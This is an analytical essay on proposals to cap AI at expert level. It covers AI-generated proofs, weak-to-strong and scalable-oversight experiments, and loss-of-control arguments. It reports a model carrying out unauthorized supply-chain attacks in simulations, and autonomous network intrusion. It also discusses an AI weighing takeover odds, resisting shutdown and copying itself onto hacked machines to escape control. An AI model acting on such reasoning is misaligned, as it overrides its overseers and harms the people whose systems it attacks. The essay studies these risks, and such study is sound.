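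Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, not whether a person could finish it. Checking a fully written-out proof is a standard example of an easy task in this sense because the time required grows roughly in line with the proof's length, but a proof can still be far too long for anyone to check.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. This determines how far the number of primes up to a given point can differ from mathematicians' estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people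 had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A person reading one line a minute for 1,800 hours a year would take about 157 years to finish it.

A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They relied on four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such proofs that had appeared nine days earlier on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the results:

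1. The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The raw proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, found no errors.

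Only the first test needs a human mathematician, and it is easy to get wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because its proof would pass every other test. Some statements are also very long. Stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of what Mathlib contains.

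The communities also took precautions against a dishonest author. They ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved, based on set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. People therefore had to trust only a short statement and a few programs much smaller than the proof, rather than Claude or Alpöge.

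Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a separate check at the University of Waterloo that covered all 175,187 files and also confirmed a more general result about a family of related functions. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, but the result does not depend on trusting the agent. He published the scripts so that others could repeat the check, and people elsewhere reached the same conclusion with their own checks.

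On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, again written with Claude. It proves the same theorems in less than half a percent of the length. Rubinstein's group ran it through six checkers, which took five hours and found no errors. A person could read this version in about eight and a half months at a line a minute, though reading every line would not guarantee understanding the proof.

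### What people understood

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge did not release an explanation in ordinary mathematical language. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he first said the explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000.

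Much of that length may be padding. The mathematician Artan Sheshmani told Beijing Daily (*167年难题迎来形式化验证 人类能否真正读懂它*, 2026) that the written version explains in detail that a real number other than one half must be either greater or less than one half. The ideas behind the proof could be much simpler than its size suggests. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI systems from three companies. It showed how the hypothesis follows from thirteen other statements, but did not fully prove any of them.

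The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of several problems, including this one. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, recognizes that the proof has been found and formally verified, but says the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" is arduous and still ahead. The institute's principles for awarding the prizes cover both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding.

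Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had already unpacked the AI proof of this weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. Within a single field, then, experts may be able to check one AI result but need a machine to check another, so a regulator couldn't put "proving theorems" as a whole into one class.

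How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want from the proof. Beijing Daily reports Sheshmani's view that people can use a theorem if they know it is true, while knowing why it is true lets them try the same method on other problems. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if the general form of the hypothesis is true. A programmer can now rely on that test without reading the proof.

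In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, and they think such a result lacks something essential. Their definition fairly describes what mathematicians want from their work, but it is a weak objection to using the theorem. Premise (1) of the oversight argument requires only that people can tell good work from bad, and in this case they can tell whether the hypothesis is true.

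### Making authors explain the work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, made human understanding a condition of publication for 2027 because AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the organizers' concerns about the number of papers, their quality, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

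STOC now requires a 20-to-30-minute video for each paper, in which an author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible and the presentation can't be AI-generated, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's call for papers also requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission.

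The organizers let authors and reviewers use language models, and a paper may contain a result that no person could have found, provided that somebody can explain it. The Riemann proof would have been hard to accept under this rule in November. Landymore quotes Alpöge as writing, "I can't produce anything readable anyway". A conference has good reason to require an explanation as well as a correct result, because people attend to learn from one another.

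The video is a weak check on AI's work. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI had written, and a clear talk can contain a false step. The videos also take time to watch. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 program committee members.

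### The human window

In the early 1980s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie called for machine reasoning that people could follow. He gave the example of chess programs that play king and pawn against king. A program can look up the right move for every position in a table of up to nearly 200,000 entries, which nobody could memorize, or it can store almost nothing and search through more moves than anyone could work through in their head. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of methods between these extremes, which use few enough facts and steps for a person to follow. He thought designers should keep programs within this window wherever an operator might have to understand a machine's decision quickly, as in the control room of a nuclear power station.

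Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a complete table for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, which strong players thought they knew how to win. In 1977, the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it against the table's defence, but he failed to do so within the fifty moves that the rules allow. He studied for a few weeks and tried again, and this time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

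Michie's demand differs from an expert-level limit because it concerns how a program reaches its answer. A superhuman program could satisfy it by using a short set of rules that nobody had thought of. A neural network could fail it even if it read retinal photographs no better than an ordinary specialist, because nobody can follow its millions of small calculations. Taken strictly, the demand would forbid most of today's AI, including many programs that are useful and easy to test.

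In 1988 Michie proposed a more ambitious standard for programs that learn. Such programs should be able to teach people what they have learned, so that the people perform better than they would have by studying the same data alone. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried something close to this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

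Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse ones. They kept the patterns that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions.

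Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The researchers had also excluded ideas that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the result is little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. Still, it is a reason not to treat experts' abilities as fixed. With good teaching, experts may learn to do some of the work that they can now only check, and they could then check it by redoing it.

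### Experiments on judging stronger systems

Researchers can't yet fully test whether people can supervise machines that are better than them at everything, so they often have a weak AI supervise a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4, then one of the best models, on answers from a GPT-2-level model that made many mistakes. They wanted to see whether GPT-4 would learn the task or copy the mistakes.

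They measured how much of the gap between the two models remained closed after this poor teaching. In symbols, with *w* for the weak supervisor's accuracy, *c* for the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and *s* for its accuracy when it learns from the supervisor:

share of the gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If a supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, and a strong model gets 90 percent right when trained on correct answers but 84 percent when trained on the supervisor's answers, the supervisor's answers have recovered 24 points of a 30-point gap, or 80 percent. Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap on a set of language tasks with a training method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers. Ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent on predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, and almost nothing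 on chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors.

The good result shows that a pupil can surpass its teacher, but not that the teacher can then judge the pupil. In the example, the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the pupil 84 percent, but the supervisor has no way to tell which of the pupil's answers are right. The researchers could measure the improvement only because they already knew the correct answers, which they wouldn't for a task beyond all experts.

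*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. The researchers had many pairs of language models compete in four games, including a debate, the party game Mafia, and a search for a backdoor that the stronger model had hidden in a program. They then calculated how well oversight would work in a chain, where each model checks a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, checks the next.

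Ability is rated on the same kind of scale as in chess. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance of successful oversight was 51.7 percent in the debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the search for a backdoor and 9.4 percent in a war game. Wider gaps lowered these chances further. A chess player 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent. The figures for chains of overseers come from a model fitted to the games. Real overseers would also have advantages that were not part of the games, such as more time and the power to shut a system down.

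Engels and colleagues' results support a modest version of premise (2), in which judging becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. Shah and colleagues also expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens, especially when systems operate at machine scale and speed, and they plan to use AI to help with oversight rather than rely on people alone. But these results don't show that human ability is a special threshold. They fit a relative limit better, which would restrict the size of the gap. The acceptable gap would also differ by task, because the same 400-point gap left the overseer with a fair chance in a debate but very little chance of finding a backdoor.

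### Checkability as the limit

A government could instead allow AI to do only tasks whose results people can reliably judge, whether or not they could have produced those results themselves. This rule follows from premise (1) alone. It would permit AlphaFold and the Riemann proof, which are hard cases for the task limit, but forbid relying on AI for some work that experts do now, such as predicting which pension reform will look better in forty years. The rule is better for oversight because it restricts AI where people can't catch its mistakes.

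Under this rule, someone would still have to decide which tasks people can reliably judge, and people overestimate how well they judge. Wen's evaluators were often sure of wrong answers. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI could confidently give answers that it knows are wrong but that people fail to catch. A regulator would therefore also have to test the checkers, for example by planting known mistakes in the work and counting how many they find.

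A check also covers only what people thought to ask. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and Xena found that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code was correct could easily have concluded that the main theorem had been checked. The problem is worse outside mathematics, where there is often no exact statement to check the work against. For example, a program can pass every test of what it should do and also send its users' passwords to a stranger.

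Being able to check a result does not make the task safe. If an AI breaks into a bank's computers, anyone can see that the attack worked, and experts can check a recipe for a poison. A rule that limits AI to tasks whose results experts can check would also need separate limits on dangerous abilities.

Experts also have to finish checking before a mistake does harm. Mathematicians could wait five hours while six programs checked the short version of the Riemann proof, because a mistake in it would have done no harm in the meantime. The decisive evidence about a new drug may be a side effect that appears ten years later. An AI agent working on a live computer network changes something with almost every command, and a reviewer who spots a bad command the next morning may be unable to undo it.

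## Whether an expert-level limit would prevent loss of control

People who discover that an AI agent has done damage overnight can at least switch it off. Some supporters of a limit fear that a much more capable system would see this coming and prevent it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems well above human ability could outmanoeuvre the people in charge of them.
2. Nobody can yet ensure that such systems have safe aims.
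3. If a system with unsafe aims outmanoeuvred people, they might never regain control, and they might all die.
4. So people should not build such systems, at least for now.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Keep the Future Human*. He considers "human-level AI" a poor standard because people differ greatly in ability and machines are better at some tasks than others. Instead, he asks which combination of properties makes a system hard to control.

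### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre distinguishes four levels of general AI. "Human-competitive" systems do a broad range of tasks about as well as an average person. "Expert-competitive" systems do most tasks at expert level and can work partly on their own. Full artificial general intelligence (AGI) does nearly every intellectual task on its own, at least as well as the top experts. Superintelligence outperforms all human experts combined. Aguirre would regulate the first two levels and forbid the last two until people know how to control them.

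Nobody is a top expert in every field, so no human reaches full AGI. His line is therefore well above expert level for general systems, and for narrow ones he draws no line at all. He thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy (they act without supervision), high generality (they handle many kinds of task) and high intelligence (they do those tasks very well):

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
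|---|---|---|---|
| A program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| A self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes |
| A reliable but limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| A system that only answers questions, but answers them brilliantly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. They could avoid this liability by showing that their system lacked one of the properties or that they could reliably control it. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide almost everything people want from AI, since physicists, for example, need better tools more than an artificial physicist.

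Aguirre's proposal is closest to a breadth limit, but it is more lenient towards systems that can't act by themselves. A system that gave brilliant advice in fifty fields would break a breadth limit, but Aguirre would allow it if it only answered questions and people still made the important decisions.

### Could people control something much more capable?

Aguirre supports premise (1) with an analogy. In it, you run a large company, and everyone else there starts working a hundred times as fast as you. By the time you have read Monday's report, your staff have done months of work. You could still give orders, but you would have little idea what they were doing. He thinks controlling a superintelligence would be harder still, like a fern trying to control General Motors.

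He also appeals to a law that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. In a simple version, *D* different things can happen to a system and its controller has *R* different responses. If no response produces the same outcome in two different situations, then:

number of possible outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*

If there are 1,000 possible situations and only 10 possible responses, at least 100 outcomes remain possible. Aguirre says that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", though he admits that the formal results are less thorough than ordinary mathematics.

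The law doesn't establish his conclusion, because a hundred possible outcomes are a problem only if some of them are unacceptable. Drivers control their cars without controlling every molecule in the engine. Similarly, cutting off the power might prevent most of the outcomes people fear from AI, though it might not work against a system that expected it and had time to prepare. A much stronger chess player usually wins, but people controlling an AI don't have to play fair and could keep the power switch out of its reach.

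Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not have this kind of control over a superintelligence, which "would absorb power, not grant it". One reason he gives is that control is a contest, and the system would be the faster and better strategist.

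People could lose control to AI systems even if the systems never rebel. *Keep the Future Human* describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. She gets an AI adviser too, and its advice is consistently good. Eventually she approves whatever it proposes, because checking would slow her down and her competitors don't check. She could overrule it in theory, but the company would suffer.

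If Aguirre is right, governments that race to build superintelligence are acting against their own interests, since the winner would lose power along with everyone else. He compares this to the late Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union realized that a nuclear attack could ruin the attacker even if nobody fired back. The comparison depends on governments accepting premises (1) and (2). A government that trusted its engineers to keep control would still have a reason to race.

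### Why the aims are in doubt

Developers can reward a system for good behaviour without knowing why it behaves well. Aguirre compares such a system to a psychopath who knows what other people consider right and acts accordingly when it suits him. Like Bostrom, he thinks that a harmless goal can lead to unsafe behaviour. A system told to make a lot of money would make none if somebody switched it off, so it would have a reason to resist.

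Current models provide some evidence for premise (2). In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the real target relies on.) The results show that developers can't yet make a leading model reliably stay within its instructions, but not that the model was trying to gain power for itself.

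An expert-level system can have unsafe aims too, so a limit at that level would have to work by making premise (1) false. The system might still have bad aims, but it would be too weak to achieve them.

It is reasonable to think that an expert-level limit would prevent loss of control. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments for AI takeover risk assume an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. A weaker system would be more likely to fail and lose the benefits of cooperating. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. An attempt is then worth 100 times its chance of success, so it should try only if that chance is above 60 percent. A single system no better than a human expert would have a far lower chance.

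The calculation changes if the system has little to lose. If it expects its developer to delete it tomorrow, and so values cooperation at only 2, a 2 percent chance of success is enough. Treating machines well might therefore reduce the danger, as might limiting their ability.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even an AI with the wrong goals would be unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people. It would more likely cooperate with them or avoid them, as agents that can hurt each other tend to do. This argument supports stopping near the human level more than going far beyond it, because an AI so capable that people could no longer hurt it would lose this reason for restraint.

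### AI research is an expert task

Aguirre concedes that expert-competitive AI might be manageable, but he thinks that "we won't get to stay at roughly human level", mainly because AI can help to improve AI. Systems that stay within an expert-level limit could therefore help to build systems that exceed it. The task limit lets them design AI because human experts already do. A performance limit allows this as long as the system is no better at research than the experts, and a breadth limit allows it because AI research is one field.

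AI already speeds up this research considerably. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation in which METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

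The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario called AI 2027, drew a dramatic conclusion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

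| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Assume that AI's research judgment keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up researchers, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that fit the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

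After weighing everything, all the forecasters expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

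Such a large change in three months shows how much depends on METR's report, which the group calls its biggest single source of evidence. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

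The forecasters have also predicted progress too early before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their dates for 2027 deserve serious attention, but they are uncertain.

In the typical case that fits the 1.7 figure, the group's model puts AI's research judgment in September 2026 at about the level of a median human researcher. This is a model estimate rather than a direct measurement. But if it is roughly right, many versions of an expert-level limit would permit systems that are already making AI progress much faster.

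This makes the limit harder to enforce but not self-defeating, since a rule against superhuman systems covers them whoever designed them. A secret project that once needed a thousand experts might need only twenty people and a lot of computers, and twenty people are much less likely to include someone who reports it. An honest developer could also exceed the limit by accident if its models improved faster than anyone could test them.

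### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machines will improve themselves as fast as Good and Chalmers suggested. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. One reason he gives is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

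Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because the parts of research that AI can't speed up would hold back the rest. Large increases in computing power also often bring only modest improvements in performance. In chess, for instance, a program's rating rises by a roughly constant number of points each time its computing power doubles, so steady progress takes exponentially more computing power.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Whether progress accelerates depends on the strength of the whole loop. Suppose AI's ability doubles in six months, and each doubling also doubles research effort. If each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, the next takes 4.5 months, the one after that takes about 3.4, and all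 later doublings finish within two years of the start. If each needs three times as much effort, the next takes nine months and the one after that 13.5, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because extra labour has already helped to double the pace. But the findings don't rule out a later shortage of computing power for experiments, and he thinks an explosion is far from inevitable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Thorstad would presumably object to that extrapolation.

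His chip example is less reassuring than it appears. Chip density kept doubling for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. If running more copies of an AI can supply 18 times as many researchers, progress need not slow as the problems get harder. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, because the copies can't supply their own chips or electricity.

If Thorstad is right that self-improvement would be slow, a limit is somewhat less urgent, since there would be more time to notice a system going past expert level and to react. Slow self-improvement would also make a limit easier to enforce, but it wouldn't help much with the dangers that exist at expert level.

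### Cheap experts

Breaking into computer networks is one of these dangers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

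*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the model, since the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start. The result shows that the skill exists and that safeguards and defenders now have to contain it, but not that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

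Companies pay human specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, so the task limit would let an AI do this work. A performance limit would also allow it, as long as the specialists do as well as the AI on the same network. But a low price can make an AI dangerous even if it is no more skilled than a specialist. Suppose a specialist charges $15,000 for an attempt that takes two weeks, and an equally skilled AI costs $200 an attempt. A criminal with a million dollars could pay for 66 attempts by specialists or 5,000 by the AI.

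Human specialists would probably refuse to help with an attack. Aguirre notes that someone with enough money could hire chemists to make a weapon today, but would struggle to find a team willing to do it. An obedient expert-level AI removes that obstacle. The same AI would also help defenders find and repair weaknesses before an attack. But defenders have to protect thousands of systems, some old and hard to repair, while an attacker needs to find only one way in.

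An AI could also escape human control by hacking. If it can break into other companies' computers, it might copy itself onto them, and its developer could then no longer stop it by switching off the developer's own machines. The AI needn't be better than human experts to do this, since human criminals already run software on computers they have broken into.

### Many experts acting together

Aguirre thinks expert-level AI might be manageable because the world is already full of clever people with their own aims, and societies more or less manage them. But societies manage people partly because people find it hard to conspire. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of telling the police, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

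Copies of one AI model are not independent in this way. If one copy would keep the secret, most of the others probably would too, because they have the same training and flaws. They can also work without sleep and share what they learn almost immediately. Their similarity also helps people, because researchers who discover how one copy behaves learn something about all of them, and a trick that catches one may catch the rest. Copies given different information may also disagree. Still, ten million expert-level copies with a common aim would be very different from ten million human experts.

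AI agents that each stay within an expert-level limit could still be dangerous in large numbers. Walmart, the largest private employer in the world, has about two million workers. A company running ten million expert-level agents would have five times as many, all able to do skilled work around the clock. Their owner might become more powerful than many governments if the agents obeyed, and if they didn't, people would face an opponent larger and better coordinated than any human organization.

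The chief executive who approves everything could also end up in the same position with expert-level AI advisers. They would only need to be cheaper and faster than her former human advisers, not wiser than she is. An expert-level limit would not restrict how many decisions people hand over to AI.

### Adding other rules

One possible reply is to keep the limit but also forbid AI systems from doing AI research. Aguirre would forbid systems that can improve themselves on their own. Few developers have enough computers to train the best models, so inspectors could concentrate on those companies. But it would be hard to decide what counts as AI research, because much of it consists of writing code, analysing data and solving mathematical problems, which programmers and scientists also do in other fields. A request to make a calculation run faster might come from a weather forecaster or from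 someone training a superintelligence. A complete ban would also stop AI from helping with AI safety research.

The ban would be easier to apply to whole projects than to individual requests. A rule could, for example, bar a developer from letting AI choose or run experiments on its next general model. Human researchers could still use AI to write code, so the rule would reduce the acceleration but not end it.

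Limiting autonomy would help with a different problem, because a system with bad aims has fewer chances to act on them if a person has to approve every important action. But a programmer can easily turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by writing a short program that carries out each answer and asks the model what to do next. Aguirre himself warns that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Requiring approval also wouldn't stop a criminal who wants an attack to succeed, because the criminal would approve every step.

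A limit on breadth would make it harder for one system to run a company or plan a takeover, because both take many skills. It would do little about hacking, because a program that could only hack would still be dangerous. Aguirre accepts that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses should likewise face stricter rules, even if it is narrow and never acts by itself.

### A way to gain time

Supporters can also admit that an expert-level limit won't last and defend it as a delay. Aguirre argues that hurrying by mistake would be much worse than waiting by mistake. If superintelligence turns out to be safe, people who waited can still build it later and most of them will benefit, but if it turns out to be unsafe, people who hurried may not get another chance. This is a strong argument for a short delay, but it weakens as the delay gets longer, because people who would have benefited die in the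 meantime.

Aguirre's own method of delay would also become less effective over time. He proposes a cap of 10^27 arithmetic operations on the computing that goes into any output of a model, including the model's training. But he cites evidence that in image recognition, the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If general models improved at that rate, after three years the cap would allow performance that would originally have required about 16 times as much computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or test models' abilities directly.

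Lifland and fellow forecasters call for an immediate industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of AI debate, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Both views can be right, since Christiano is worried mainly about models that don't exist yet.

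An advantage of a pause at expert level over a complete stop is that researchers could use the permitted systems to study how to control more capable ones. But systems good enough at AI research to help with this could also help anyone who wanted to break the limit.

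## What the limit would cost in discoveries and jobs

If governments could enforce an expert-level limit, people would do without some very useful machines. Some supporters might accept that loss to protect jobs, but the limit probably would not protect jobs.

### Protein shapes and hurricanes

A task limit or a performance limit in force in 2020 would have forbidden AlphaFold. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that its median error in placing a protein's backbone in the 2020 CASP competition was 0.96 angstroms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's was 2.8 angstroms. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, whereas laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 in about fifty years.

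Under a limit, biologists could still have measured the shape of any protein they cared enough about, though far more slowly. AlphaFold's predictions are less reliable than measurements. *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses and Accelerate but Do Not Replace Experimental Structure Determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared the two and found that even some predictions with very high confidence scores were wrong in overall shape or local detail. Finding a protein's shape is only an early step towards a medicine, so nobody can yet say how many patients would have been worse off without AlphaFold.

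The people who would suffer from worse hurricane forecasts are easier to identify. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years. The company tested its cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found that its three-day forecasts were as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts, which gives people more time to leave.

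That test compared the model only with other programs, but a later comparison shows it outperforming human experts. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that up to 6 September the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, with up to 30 percent less error at five days. A 30 percent reduction would cut a 300-kilometre error to 210 kilometres. The comparison covers only part of one season, but the result is a clear improvement on the model's first live test. Fortune (2025) reported that for Hurricane Erin the model's forecasts were best for the first 72 hours, although officials prepare evacuations three to five days ahead.

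The task limit would permit the hurricane model, because human forecasters already predict where storms will go, but a performance limit would forbid it or force its developers to add errors to its forecasts. In October 2025 the model predicted five days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. Google DeepMind says the prediction helped the center forecast, for the first time, that a storm with Category 1 winds would reach Category 5. One storm is little evidence of the model's average accuracy, but deliberately worsening the forecast for a storm like Melissa could kill people.

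### Results in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made at least some progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid product.

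About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code that a computer can check, according to the mathematicians' blog Xena. People have to judge the rest, and they have already found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. At 40 hours each, checking the roughly 400 manuscripts without code would take one referee about nine years of full-time work. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

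A performance limit would have forbidden these results, since other mathematicians had tried many of the problems and failed. The task limit might have allowed them, depending on how a court described the task. Most people would not notice their absence for a long time, because pure mathematics usually has no practical use for years, if ever. But some of the results that OpenAI announced earlier in the year concern error-correcting codes and cryptography, which computers use to send and protect data.

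### Narrow systems and general ones

Supporters of a breadth limit can reply that it avoids most of these losses. AlphaFold and the hurricane model each do one kind of task, so both would remain legal under a breadth limit. Aguirre's exemption for narrow tools would also keep them legal.

It would not save the mathematics. OpenAI describes the model behind the October release as an internal frontier model, and links the same model to its September solution of a famous problem about the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that this proof shows how the standard equations can break down in finite time. The company's other results make it clearer that nobody built a special program for mathematics. A geometry result from May came from a general-purpose reasoning model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-6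 Astra, which can also prepare a tax return, produced ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing for all ten cost about $2,000. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with Claude, which is also a general model.

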